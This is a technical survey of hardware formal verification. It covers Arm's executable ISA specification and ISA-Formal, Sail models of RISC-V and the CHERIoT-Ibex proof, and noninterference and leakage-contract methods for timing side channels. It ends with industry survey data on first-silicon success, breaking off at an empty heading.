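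The manuals for Arm's application processors and microcontrollers together had over 6,000 pages, 1,570 instruction encodings and 50,000 lines of pseudocode. The pseudocode looked like a programming language, but Reid had to infer its grammar and types from examples and negotiate the unclear points with Arm's architects. Arm now calls the resulting language Arm Specification Language (ASL).

The first clean-up changed about 12% of the lines. Most of the errors were slips that would cause problems for a program but not for a reader. Filling the gaps was harder. In some places a comment stood in for the code, and writing the code exposed cases that nobody had settled. The manual had no pseudocode for the basic cycle of fetching, decoding and executing an instruction, and the rules for that cycle were scattered through the text.

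The control registers surprised Reid most. A simple table can describe all but 68 of the application architecture's 3,951 register fields. Those 68 needed their own code. A timer's value, for example, changes every cycle even when nothing writes to it.

Arm (2018) reports that in testing, the specification at first did not parse, then couldn't get out of reset, and then couldn't execute its first instruction. Arm already had a large collection of programs for testing its processors, and Reid ran them on the specification. The 64-bit application suite has over 11,000 programs that execute 2.5 billion instructions. The specification eventually ran at about 5,000 instructions per second, so one pass would take a single machine almost six days.

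By 2016 the microcontroller specification passed every test Reid ran. The application specification passed all the tests of ordinary instructions, 99% of the memory tests and 98% of the tests for switching between 32-bit and 64-bit modes. These figures exclude debugging and multiprocessor tests, which make up just under half of the total.

One failure revealed a conflict between the English text and the pseudocode. Arm's reference simulator followed the English, while the test had originally followed the pseudocode. Somebody had noticed the conflict and changed the test to match the simulator. The architects told Reid that the pseudocode was right, so Arm had to correct the English, the test and the simulator. Reid concluded that Arm's full requirements had always been spread across the official manual, the test suite, the simulator and the processors.

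### ISA-Formal

An executable specification let Arm check its processors' RTL. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes translating ASL into Verilog and giving the result to a commercial model checker together with the design.

A pipelined processor often forwards a result to the next instruction before storing it in a register, which programmers must not notice. To compare the design with the specification, engineers write an abstraction function, which works out from the pipeline what the programmer-visible registers hold just before and just after an instruction finishes. They also add a "pipeline follower", extra logic that carries the instruction's code along until then. The property for addition is

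`ADD_retiring |-> (ADD_result == post.R[ADD_Rd])`

When an addition finishes, its destination register must hold the sum of the two source registers' earlier values. The model checker starts with an empty pipeline and allows any instructions before the addition, so checking this single property can also expose faults that other instructions cause.

In one design that starts two instructions at a time, an instruction could read its input from the wrong place. This happened only after a conditional instruction whose condition had failed, and only if the instructions occupied particular parts of the pipeline. The shortest sequence that triggered the fault had five instructions. Engineers wrote roughly a dozen properties by hand, and the model checker found the fault in two minutes.

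Another bug, in a decoder that merges certain pairs of instructions to save time, sometimes allowed an unsafe merge. Arm tested that merging happened when it should, but testing is poorly suited to showing that it never happens otherwise.

Arm tried the method on three nearly finished processors, then adopted it for five more, from simple microcontrollers to processors that execute instructions out of order. Arm (2017) names eight designs checked this way: the Cortex-A32, A35, A53, A55, R52, M4, M7 and M33.

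| Area | Share of bugs found |
|---|---|
| Floating-point and vector instructions | 25% |
| Memory instructions | 21% |
| Branches | 21% |
| Integer instructions and basic pipeline control | 18% |
| Exceptions | 8% |
| System instructions | 7% |

The two largest sources, floating-point and memory instructions, depend on units that ISA-Formal does not check. For floating-point, the engineers compared results only for a few simple inputs, such as 0, 1 and infinity, which was enough to find errors in the logic that moves numbers to and from the unit. Reid and colleagues publish these percentages but not the number of bugs, which makes the method's yield hard to compare with Intel's.

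Most processors needed around 2,500 lines of supporting code, mainly for the abstraction function and the follower. In the trials, junior engineers did most of the work under expert supervision. The method takes much less work than the twenty person-years Intel spent on the Core i7, but it also achieves less. Arm uses bounded model checking, so a clean result is not a proof, and instruction fetch, memory management and the mechanism for taking exceptions are left to other checks.

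### Who guards the guards?

Checking a processor also tests the specification, or at least people's understanding of it. In one case the model checker reported a bug involving an unpredictable instruction whose condition had failed. Reid had assumed that such an instruction does nothing, but the architects had recently clarified that it is unpredictable even when its condition fails. An ordinary test could hardly have found the misunderstanding, because almost any behaviour would have passed.

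But like equivalence checking, ISA-Formal misses any mistake that the design shares with its specification. Reid (2017), in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, points out that a processor specification describes what happens but is bad at expressing what must never happen. An extension can therefore break a security guarantee without anyone noticing.

Reid found such guarantees in the manual's English prose and wrote them as a second, higher-level specification, which processor designers without training in formal methods could review. A solver then checked the detailed specification against it. *Who guards the guards?* (Reid 2017) reports twelve bugs in the microcontroller specification, which Arm had already tested extensively. Two were security bugs, and Arm fixed all twelve.

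The second text does not help if it shares the first one's mistakes, as happened with Intel's underflow bug, and Reid treats this as one of the main problems to solve. Even two independent texts do not protect against an attack nobody has thought of. In earlier work on the same architecture, however, Reid traced how secret data could move during an interrupt and found possible attacks that the architects had not considered.

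### Sail, RISC-V and riscv-formal

Arm publicly released its application specification in 2017, as Arm's *How can you trust formally verified software?* (2017) describes. Academic researchers translated it into Sail, their own language for instruction sets, and also wrote Sail models of RISC-V and CHERI, a set of security extensions. The Arm and RISC-V models are complete enough to boot Linux. Tools can use a single Sail model to generate a simulator and definitions for several theorem provers.

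In Sail, the core of RISC-V's instruction for adding a constant is

`ADDI => X(rs1) + immext`

where `immext` is the constant, extended to the width of a register. RISC-V has no condition flags, so this is much simpler than Arm's comparison. Five related instructions share the same definition and differ only in one such line each.

In 2020 RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, chose the Sail model as its official reference. Groups that propose an extension now have to add it to the model before ratification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) notes that some extensions received waivers from this requirement, and that the model still lacked a memory-protection extension that had reached version 1.0 in 2021.

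Designers can also use riscv-formal, an open framework of ready-made properties for RISC-V processors. They add standard output signals to the processor, called RVFI, that show what each completed instruction read and wrote. The framework checks these signals against the ISA, so the same properties work on processors with very different pipelines, just as Gisselquist's AXI properties work on different peripherals. Ploix and colleagues used only a few of the signals because RVFI gives a limited view of the control registers.

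Axiomise, Darbari's company, sells a proof kit for RISC-V. In *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors*, it claims to have found bugs in processors that their makers had already verified and sent for manufacture.

### The CHERIoT-Ibex proof

Ploix and colleagues set out to prove that a whole processor matches its Sail specification for runs of any length, a more ambitious goal than finding bugs. The processor was CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's version of a small open-source RISC-V processor for embedded devices.

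CHERI replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities. A capability is an address together with the range of memory it can be used to access, a set of permissions and a tag bit that marks it as valid. A program can make a new capability only from an existing one, and it can reduce the range and permissions but never extend them. CHERI's security depends on this rule, called monotonicity.

To save space, the processor compresses the range into a few bits that are relative to the address. Changing the address can therefore accidentally move the range, and the processor must clear the tag whenever that would happen.

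The proof has several layers.

| Layer | What the tool proves |
|---|---|
| Stored capabilities | Extra bits that the processor keeps to speed up decompression always match the capability |
| Instructions | Each instruction changes the registers as the Sail model does |
| Continuity | Each instruction starts from the state in which the Sail model left the previous one |
| Memory | The processor sends the same memory requests as the model |
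| Liveness | The next comparison with the model always comes within a bounded time |

The instruction layer, which resembles ISA-Formal, found most of the bugs. It is not enough by itself because the processor's own control signals move the pipeline follower, so a fault in those signals could also make the check unreliable. The continuity layer covers such faults. Liveness rules out a processor that avoids an error only because it never reaches another comparison.

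Together, the layers imply by induction that if the processor and the Sail model start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they will produce the same stream of memory requests forever. According to Ploix's slides, he and his colleagues checked this induction in the theorem prover Lean. Proving the individual layers required many inductive invariants, which the researchers found mostly by hand, by studying failed proofs.

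They found around 30 bugs, nearly all in the new capability features. In one, the processor subtracted the size of a memory access from the upper end of the permitted range and compared the address with the result. If the upper end was 0 and the access was four bytes long, the subtraction wrapped around to $2^{32} - 4$, so a program could reach memory outside its range.

Another bug came from a false assumption. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the running code's capability with the current address in it. The designers left out the usual check on changing a capability's address because they thought the instruction-fetch logic would already have caught any address outside the range. But if a program jumped out of range and an interrupt arrived before memory responded, nothing had caught the address yet.

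Ploix and colleagues say four of the bugs broke monotonicity, though five of those they describe seem to. The design was still at an early stage, and they expect intensive simulation would have found some of the bugs. They also verified the original Ibex, which had been extensively tested, and found one bug in its memory protection.

Their result has several limits:

- They did not attempt complete proofs for the multiplication and division instructions, and suggest symbolic trajectory evaluation for these.
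- They assumed that memory grants and answers each request within ten cycles, and that the processor and the model agree at the first comparison.
- They excluded debug mode and memory bus errors, which the Sail model does not describe.
- They switched off an optional set of bit-manipulation instructions, in which another group has found a bug.
- They compared the processor with their own modified copy of the Sail model.

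The modifications were needed partly because the official model was too strict. For example, after a breakpoint instruction, the standard's English text allows one register to hold either 0 or the instruction's address, but the model allowed only the address. The processor also clears a capability's tag in some cases where the model would keep it. This is safe, but the researchers had to allow for it in the comparison.

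### Why the cost was bearable

Ploix's talk describes the proofs as about three years of work. The researchers didn't have to write the specification. An earlier team had translated parts of a CHERI specification from Sail by hand, but had time to specify only successful runs, even though an instruction could fail in more than a dozen ways. Ploix and colleagues built a compiler from Sail to SystemVerilog, which gave them all the cases.

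Arm's specification was expensive too, but Arm could spread the cost. Its architects were already writing the pseudocode for the manual, and its engineers had already built the tests. Once the specification worked, a new processor needed only about 2,500 lines of its own. *Creating Formal Specifications of Real World Artifacts* (Reid, 2017) gives a figure of 16 billion Arm processors a year.

An instruction set also lasts much longer than a chip. Customers expect old programs to run on new processors, so most changes only add to the specification. Simulators, compilers, debuggers and proofs about software can all use the same text, and each use may expose errors that the others missed. Reid (2018) advises anyone writing a formal specification to give it many uses and plan for its adoption into the official documents. A specification for a block that appears in only one chip has none of these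 advantages.

### IEEE P3109

Arm had to extract a formal specification from a manual. The working group for P3109, a proposed standard for the very short numbers used in machine learning, instead generates much of its draft's text from formal specifications. IEEE authorised the project in February 2023. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) explains that the group first proves properties of the specifications, and a program then generates the definitions of operations from them.

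For instance, division converts both operands to real numbers, applies the first matching rule from a list and rounds the result. Under one rule, dividing any number by zero gives "not a number", whereas IEEE 754 usually gives infinity. In one four-bit format, the positive values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Dividing 1 by 1.5 gives 0.667, which rounds to 0.75.

There are only 256 pairs of four-bit operands, so an engineer could check this divider by trying them all. The number of formats is a bigger problem. The draft leaves the number of bits open but suggests fewer than 16, which allows 442 formats. The two operands and the result may each have a different format, so a general proof for division alone can cover over 86 million combinations, before counting the rounding modes.

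Nagarakatte (2026) presents another formal model of the standard, written in Lean. It is useful as a second version but not fully independent, because IEEE (2026) lists Nagarakatte as a contributor to the draft.

According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), the group has submitted its draft standard and IEEE is reviewing it for approval. Under the draft, chip makers won't have to provide division. They may offer approximate versions of operations if they state the accuracy, so a chip won't always have to return the exactly defined result.

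### What an instruction set leaves open

A processor specification has to allow different designs. Arm's manual marks some behaviour as unpredictable and lets each maker choose other details, such as the number of protected memory regions. A formal version that fixes one of these choices will reject correct processors, as the breakpoint rule in Sail would have done.

The order of memory accesses is harder to specify. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 0 in memory. One processor writes 1 to $x$ and then reads $y$, while another writes 1 to $y$ and then reads $x$. If the four steps happened one at a time, at least one processor would read a 1. On Arm both may read 0, because a write can wait in a buffer while the following read goes ahead. A description of one instruction at a time on one processor can't express which outcomes are legal. Reid's specifications leave out memory ordering, which researchers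 have modeled separately.

An ISA also doesn't specify how long an instruction takes. This lets a cheap microcontroller and a fast phone processor run the same programs, but a processor that matches its specification exactly can still reveal secret data through its timing. Another research group found such a leak in CHERIoT-Ibex.

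## 2018 to 2026: specifying that a chip does not leak secrets

In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that use timing to read data the attacker has no permission to see. Fast processors start many instructions before it is clear whether they should run, and throw away the results if they should not. An attacker's program can use this to read a secret byte from forbidden memory and use it to choose the address of a second read. The processor cancels both reads and restores the registers, but the second read may already have copied some memory into the cache. The program then times reads from 256 places, one for each possible value of the byte, and the fastest read shows what the secret byte was.

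In *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, McLellan (2019) reports a talk by Intel's Eli Singerman and points out that processors vulnerable to Spectre met their specifications. Even a perfect formal tool would have passed them, because the specifications left out what a processor must not do. Reid had already pointed out this weakness in Arm's specifications. McLellan adds that the weakness had been in plain view for 20 years, and that Intel's fixes for chips already in use slowed them down and cost a lot of money.

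An ISA specifies nearly everything a programmer needs to know to predict what a program will compute. It does not specify how long the program will take, which someone who wants to keep a key secret also needs to know. Checking the design more thoroughly against the same ISA would therefore not have revealed leaks through timing.

### Noninterference and a leaky multiplier

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had defined a suitable requirement, noninterference, in 1982. Let $O$ be everything an observer can see, tick by tick, when a processor runs program $P$ on public data $M$ and secret data $K$. The secrets have no effect on the observer if, for every $P$ and $M$ and every pair of secrets $K$ and $K'$,

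$$O(P, M, K) = O(P, M, K').$$

A small multiplier shows how a correct circuit can leak a secret. It multiplies a public number $a$ by a secret four-bit number $s$. At each tick, if the lowest bit of $s$ is 1, it adds $a$ to a total. It then doubles $a$ and shifts $s$ one place to the right. The output `ready` is 1 when $s$ is 0. Here are two runs that start with $a = 5$.

| Tick | Rest of $s$, starting from 3 | `ready` | Rest of $s$, starting from 12 | `ready` |
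|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0011 | 0 | 1100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0001 | 0 | 0110 | 0 |
| 2 | 0000 | **1** | 0011 | **0** |
| 3 | 0000 | 1 | 0001 | 0 |
| 4 | 0000 | 1 | 0000 | 1 |

Both products, 15 and 60, are correct, but an observer who sees only `ready` learns that the first secret is 2 or 3 and that the second is at least 8.

No assertion about a single run can express noninterference. A multiplier that always takes two ticks leaks nothing through its timing, and neither does one that always takes four, so an assertion that expressed noninterference would have to accept every run of both. It would also accept both runs in the table, because from the outside the first looks like a run of the two-tick multiplier and the second like a run of the four-tick one. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs.

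An engineer could instead require every multiplication to take exactly four ticks. This ordinary assertion rules out the leak, but it also fixes the speed, which isn't necessary for secrecy. Requiring a fixed time would not work for a cache, which saves time only because some reads are faster than others.

The usual solution is to put two copies of the design into one circuit, much like the miter in equivalence checking, except that both halves are the same design. One run of the combined circuit then contains two runs of the original. The copies start in the same state with the same public inputs, while their secrets may differ:

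`assume property (@(posedge clk) a_1 == a_2);`

`assert property (@(posedge clk) ready_1 == ready_2);`

An ordinary model checker can handle this, and for the multiplier it returns a pair of runs like those in the table. If the designer adds a counter that always waits four ticks, `ready` depends only on the counter. The proof then only needs the fact that the counters in both runs always match, so it doesn't involve the multiplication that made correctness proofs so hard.

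The second copy of a whole processor takes a lot of computation to check, because it doubles the bits of storage and so squares the number of possible states. Much of the research since 2018 has been about avoiding that extra computation.

### Labels on wires and in source code

Some older methods avoid the second copy by tracking where secrets can go. Gate-level information-flow tracking gives every wire an extra bit that marks it as secret or public. If an "and" gate has a secret input and a public 0, its output is public because it is 0 whatever the secret is, but with a public 1 the output is secret. In the multiplier, `ready` would be marked secret because the circuit computes it from $s$.

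Such rules can raise false alarms. The exclusive or of a secret bit with itself is always 0, but a rule applied to the gate alone still marks the output as secret. More precise rules need more logic. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018) describes gate-level tracking as a method for selected modules, such as an encryption unit or a bus controller, that becomes too complex for larger systems. The method relied on simulation, so it could also miss rare cases.

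In SecVerilog, the designer labels each storage element in the source code with a security type, and the language's rules restrict which elements secret data may flow into. Fadiheh and colleagues object that it is hard to label a design that has thousands of state bits, and that a new security property may require new labels.

### Unique Program Execution Checking

Fadiheh and colleagues proposed a two-copy method that needs no labels and no guess about the path a secret might take. The user only has to say which memory location is protected. Both copies of the system hold the same data except at that location, and the property is

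$$AG(\mathit{protected} \wedge \mathit{micro}_1 = \mathit{micro}_2 \rightarrow AG\ \mathit{soc}_1 = \mathit{soc}_2).$$

Here $\mathit{micro}$ stands for all the registers outside memory, including those hidden from programmers, and $\mathit{soc}$ includes at least the visible ones. If the copies agree at some point, they must agree from then on, whatever program runs. A difference in a visible register, or in the tick at which it changes, is a leak, while a difference in a hidden register is only a warning.

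The tool starts from any state in which the copies agree, not from a reset, so a window of a few ticks can cover the end of a very long program. Many of these states can never occur, but most of them don't cause false alarms, because both copies misbehave in the same way. The researchers exclude the ones that would by assuming, for example, that the cache follows its protocol and that the operating system does not itself reveal the secret.

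They tested the method on RocketChip, an open-source RISC-V design that executes its instructions in order. Many people believed that such simple processors were safe from attacks like Meltdown. The researchers showed otherwise with an attack they call Orc, which exploits a cache that makes a read wait if an earlier write to the same cache line is unfinished. In simplified form, the cache has 256 lines and the last eight bits of an address select one of them. The attack tries each line in turn:

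1. The program writes to the guessed line, using its own memory.
2. It tries to read the secret from the forbidden address.
3. It tries to use the secret as the address of another read.

The processor cancels steps 2 and 3. But if the secret's last eight bits match the guess, the last read has to wait for the write, so the program takes slightly longer. After at most 256 tries, the attacker has one byte of the secret.

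The original RocketChip is not vulnerable to this attack. The researchers made it vulnerable by changing 17 of its roughly 250,000 lines, which also made the design faster. They planted a Meltdown-style flaw in another version. Both modified versions passed all the tests in the RISC-V framework.

| RocketChip version | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, secret not in the cache | Secret reaches no register | 35 minutes |
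| Original, secret in the cache | 20 warnings, no leak | 3 hours, plus short follow-up proofs |
| Orc flaw planted | Leak within 4 ticks | 3 minutes |
| Meltdown-style flaw planted | Leak within 9 ticks | 18 minutes |

Resolving the 20 warnings took ten person-days, because someone had to work out why the secret would spread no further in each case. The method also found a bug in the original RocketChip design. The ISA lets software lock a range of memory until the next restart, but RocketChip left the range's start address unlocked, so privileged software could change it. An ordinary functional check could also have found this bug.

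*MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) extends the idea from the processor to a whole microcontroller, and *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) uses it to prove that a circuit's timing does not depend on its data. *VeriCHERI* (2024) adapts it to processors with capabilities, where protected data may enter the processor core but must not influence any register that the attacker can see.

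### Leakage contracts

Some programs have to work with secrets. Encryption software must read its key, and if it branches on a bit of that key, its running time will differ on almost any processor. Demanding plain noninterference for every program would reject the processor for something the programmer did. A leakage contract divides the responsibility:

$$\text{if } O_{\text{ISA}}(P, M, K) = O_{\text{ISA}}(P, M, K') \text{ then } O_{\text{chip}}(P, M, K) = O_{\text{chip}}(P, M, K').$$

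$O_{\text{ISA}}$ lists what each instruction is allowed to reveal, such as the direction of a branch or the address of a read. $O_{\text{chip}}$ is what the attacker sees. If a program's secrets do not affect $O_{\text{ISA}}$, the processor must ensure that they do not affect $O_{\text{chip}}$ either.

In *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023), Wang, Mohr and colleagues built a checker called LeaVe and looked for the strictest contract that each of several small processors satisfies. They assumed an attacker who sees only when each instruction finishes.

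| Processor | What its timing may reveal | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | Which instructions run | 7 minutes |
| Sodor | The same, and branch outcomes | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default version | The same as Sodor, whether a divisor is 0, and whether memory accesses are aligned | 25 hours |
| Ibex with a one-line cache | The same as Sodor, whether a divisor is 0, and memory addresses | 23 hours |
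| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | The same as the default version, and the numbers multiplied | 22 hours |

Each entry in the middle column corresponds to a feature of the design. Ibex takes one cycle to divide by zero and 37 for any other division. Sodor always predicts that a branch will not jump, and loses time if it does. LeaVe could not prove the stricter contract for Sodor, and returned as a counterexample a branch whose target is the next instruction. The same instructions follow whether or not the branch jumps, but the timing shows whether the branch condition was true.

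LeaVe finds its own inductive invariants. It starts with one candidate for each register, that the register has the same value in both copies, and drops each candidate that a counterexample refutes. If the remaining candidates imply that instructions finish at the same time in both copies, the proof is complete. If not, the design may leak or the candidates may have been too simple, and the result doesn't show which.

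LeaVe also assumes that the processor computes the right results, which engineers have to verify separately. Wang and colleagues proved that this separation is sound, and on Sodor it cut verification time from 33.5 hours to under two. Their proofs for the RISC-V processors also assume that no interrupts or exceptions occur. Their contracts do not cover instructions that the processor starts early and then cancels, so LeaVe gives no assurance about Spectre.

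Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, studied processors that run instructions early and out of order. Checking a contract directly takes four machines: two simple models of the ISA, to test whether the program obeys its side of the contract, and two copies of the real processor. Tan and colleagues noticed that the real processor already produces the information the models would supply, since it records results only for instructions that were supposed to run. They added logic to extract this information and dropped the two models. Writing the extra logic took three to ten hours per processor.

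With four machines, none of the secure designs could be proved secure within seven days. With two machines, a commercial model checker proved a small out-of-order processor secure in 151 minutes. LeaVe produced no result for that design. The researchers also examined BOOM, a much larger open-source processor, and found an attack in two hours. The attack program reads a secret from a misaligned address. This causes an exception, but by then a later instruction has already used the secret as an address. Earlier work with Unique Program Execution Checking had missed this attack because its users had to list the possible causes of early execution and had listed only wrong branch predictions.

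After the researchers excluded misaligned addresses, the tool took 8.7 hours to find another attack. When they excluded that one too, it ran for 24 hours without an answer. They obtained no complete proof for a corrected BOOM. Proof time grows exponentially with the number of instructions in progress at once. Their small processor allows four, while realistic ones usually allow over a hundred.

Contracts may become easier to write. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) derives them automatically from a template, then checks that they hold for runs of any length. Like LeaVe's contracts, these cannot yet permit leaks from instructions that the processor cancels.

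### Intel's search for leftover data

Intel approached the problem from its arithmetic proofs. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, examined the execution cluster of a Core processor, which by then implemented more than 5,000 micro-operations. The cluster's circuits have no information about which data are secret. But each operation has known source data, so the researchers could treat everything else as secret. Their requirement was that an operation's result depend on nothing but its sources:

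$$\mathit{wb} = \mathit{spec}(\mathit{src}) \quad \text{for some function } \mathit{spec}.$$

The Core i7 proofs used a similar equation, but the engineers had to write $\mathit{spec}$ themselves, whereas here it is enough that such a function exists. Where an operation's specification defines the whole result, the old proof already guarantees that one exists. The risk is in results that the specification leaves undefined, such as the quotient after a division by zero.

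In one example, an eight-bit operation follows a 16-bit operation on the hexadecimal number 215A. To save power, the chip stops the clock for the upper half of the circuit during the eight-bit operation, so that half still holds 21. The 21 then appears in the upper half of the eight-bit result, which nobody specified. No functional test would fail, because the tests ignore those bits.

Symbolic simulation makes such leftovers easy to spot. Each variable is named for the wire and tick it came from, so a program can list the names in a result and flag any that do not belong to the sources. Bar Kama and Kaivola note that SystemVerilog Assertions could not express this check, because it concerns variables' names, not their values.

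About 2,000 of the operations write to the result wires the researchers chose to study. Of these, 89.4% had fully specified results, 8.4% had partly undefined results that depended only on the operation's sources, and 2.2%, or roughly 44 operations, failed the check. A failure could be a false alarm, so engineers traced each one. In about two months they found several previously unknown ways for data to leak out of the cluster, and Intel dealt with them before the product was finished. The work went quickly because Intel already had specifications and simulations for every operation.

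### Hardfails

*HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people and commercial tools find security bugs. Working with engineers from Intel, the researchers planted bugs, many modelled on published vulnerabilities, in two open-source chip designs and invited 54 teams to find them. The teams mostly read the RTL and ran simulations. The researchers also tried two commercial formal tools on PULPissimo, the more complex of the two designs. Their final list for PULPissimo has 31 bugs, ten of which were in the design before they planted any.

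| | Found by teams | Missed by teams |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a formal tool | 8 | 7 |
| Missed by both formal tools | 11 | 5 |

The tools and the teams found rather different flaws. The teams missed a password check that compared only 31 of 32 bits, which a formal tool found, but they noticed a password written directly into the RTL that the tools missed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since there were many teams and they had only eight hours for this design.

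Both missed an encryption unit that did not work, an insecure hash function, an encryption key in unprotected memory, a disabled security feature and an enable signal stuck at 1. Some of these are hard to classify as bugs without further information. For example, a circuit can compute an insecure hash function correctly, and a tool will flag it only if someone has specified which function the chip should use.

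Dessouky and colleagues blame the misses on four weaknesses of the tools, which can miss a bug that involves too many modules to analyse together, depends on timing, involves the contents of a cache, or depends on software. The key illustrates the last weakness, because the RTL alone doesn't show whether it is safe. On a real chip, the startup software decides where to store the key and which parts of memory to protect.

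Dessouky and colleagues go too far in claiming that the industry's standard tools can't model timing leaks. Their example is the Ariane processor, which takes a different number of cycles to reject a forbidden address than an unmapped one. But Fadiheh and colleagues had already found timing leaks with a commercial property checker, and Tan and colleagues later did so with JasperGold, the product family that Dessouky and colleagues had tested. The tools could find these leaks once somebody had built the two-copy model and written the property. The limit on the number of modules is harder to overcome, as the unfinished proofs for BOOM show.

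### Deciding what is secret and who is watching

All these methods leave some decisions to people, and those decisions can reverse the result. Tan and colleagues tested a defence that stops a processor from passing loaded data to later instructions until the load is final. They proved the defence secure in 66 minutes under a contract in which the program never loads secrets into registers. Under a contract that lets the program hold secrets in registers but not use them in ways that affect timing, such as in addresses, their tool found an attack on the same circuit in 0.4 seconds.

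A contract can also be too permissive. If it allows timing to reveal the contents of every register, any processor satisfies it. The variable-time multiplier in Ibex passes because its contract allows multiplications to reveal their operands, so programmers have to keep secrets out of multiplications. They can do this only if the chip's maker tells them which instructions are affected. Intel and Arm now publish information about which instructions take the same time for all data.

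The specification also depends on what the attacker is assumed to see. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see when instructions finish. Tan and colleagues assume one who can also see the addresses sent to memory, but they exclude attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. The repaired multiplier, which always takes four ticks, passes a timing check, but it still performs one addition for every 1 in the secret, so someone with a probe on the power supply might be able to count the additions.

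## 2022 to 2026: what surveys, respins and errata show

Most published accounts of formal verification come from teams with a success to report. Engineer surveys and chip makers' lists of known faults give a broader view, indicating how many projects use formal tools, how often chips need a respin, and what kinds of bug still reach customers.

### How many projects use formal tools

Siemens commissions Wilson Research Group to survey the industry every two years. The 2022 survey covered 980 engineers. According to SemiWiki's summary of the answers for chips other than FPGAs, 72% of projects used SystemVerilog Assertions, 35% used formal property checking, and 32% used formal apps, which the survey calls automatic formal checks.

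Property checking is more common on large designs. Semiconductor Engineering reports that about half of projects above ten million gates use it. It also reports that only half of the projects with assertions use formal tools, so many assertions run only in simulation. By 2022, then, writing properties was routine, but proving them was common only on large chips. These figures don't cover equivalence checking, which had been standard for years.

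Growth had been slow. Siemens reports that property checking grew by 4.2% a year from 2012 and automatic checks by 6%, which implies 2012 levels of about 23% and 18%. FPGA projects were further behind in 2022, with almost 25% using property checking and more than 15% using automatic checks. Their engineers can reprogram a faulty chip, so they have less to gain from finding every bug early. FPGA projects also let more bugs through. In 2024, 87% had at least one significant bug in production, according to Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*.

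Sigasi, which sells design software, also quotes annual growth rates from the 2024 survey for chips other than FPGAs, 5.8% for property checking and 8.7% for automatic checks. If these rates are also measured from 2012, adoption in 2024 was roughly 46% and 49% respectively. Such increases would be very large for two years, and they coincide with a change in how Siemens found its participants. The detailed charts for 2026 are in Siemens's *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas* (2026), which only registered members can open. The public summaries give no adoption rate for formal tools.

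### The fall in first-silicon success

Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that 30% to 33% of projects achieved first-silicon success in the surveys from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when 26% did. The figure has fallen sharply since 2020.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-silicon success | 24% | 14.4% | 5% |
| Projects behind schedule | 66% | 75% | Most |
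| Designs with embedded processors | 74% | 84% | Nearly all |
| Participants, including FPGA engineers | 980 | 597 | 604 |
| Source of participants | Industry lists | Sample provider | Sample provider |

In 2026, 320 of the participants worked on chips other than FPGAs, so the 5% represents about 16 people. A random sample of 320 has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. That is too small to explain the fall from 14.4%, so either the industry or the mix of participants changed.

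The table shows that results got worse as the use of formal methods grew. The survey isn't enough to conclude that the methods don't work, partly because the projects that use formal tools most are also the hardest. In 2022 only 13% of designs with between ten million and a billion gates succeeded first time, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and property checking was most common in designs above ten million gates. In the invented example below, property checking helps both small and large projects.

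| Projects | Number | First-silicon successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with property checking | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Small, without | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Large, with property checking | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Large, without | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All with property checking | 80 | 19 | 24% |
| All without | 120 | 36 | 30% |

Users do better in each size class but worse overall, because most of them have large designs. The actual survey may also contain an effect that makes users look better. Peter Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins in 2024. This is encouraging, but teams that can afford formal specialists can probably afford more of everything else too.

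### Different projects and different participants

Many companies that used to buy chips now design their own, including car makers, operators of large data centres and consumer brands. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster reports that the decline in first-silicon success is especially pronounced among these newcomers. Established firms also have more to do. Matt Graham of the tool maker Cadence says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without hiring in proportion.

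A respin isn't always a failure, either. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another tool maker, says in the same article that some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins. A company in a hurry may prefer to test early silicon in the lab and correct it later, especially if the chip is for its own use and the respin is already in the budget. The survey counts such a project the same way as one that found a disastrous bug.

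The change in recruitment makes the long-term trend even harder to read. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that until 2022 participants came from industry lists, including the membership of Verification Academy, Siemens' own training site. From 2024 they came from a company that supplies survey participants, and they had to pass screening questions about their experience. More of them were responsible for whole systems. Siemens therefore warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent.

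Its documents give different dates for this. The introduction to Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) still describes a random sample from several industry lists. The later paper is probably right, because it addresses the question specifically. It also reports that many participants in 2024 skipped certain questions. In 2026, most questions had a nonresponse rate of 5% or less.

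The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is therefore the most reliable, since Siemens recruited both groups in the same way. But Siemens notes particularly strong participation in 2026 from people working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. These are among the most complicated chips made, and a sample with more of them will include more respins even if every kind of project is doing as well as before.

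### What engineers blame for respins

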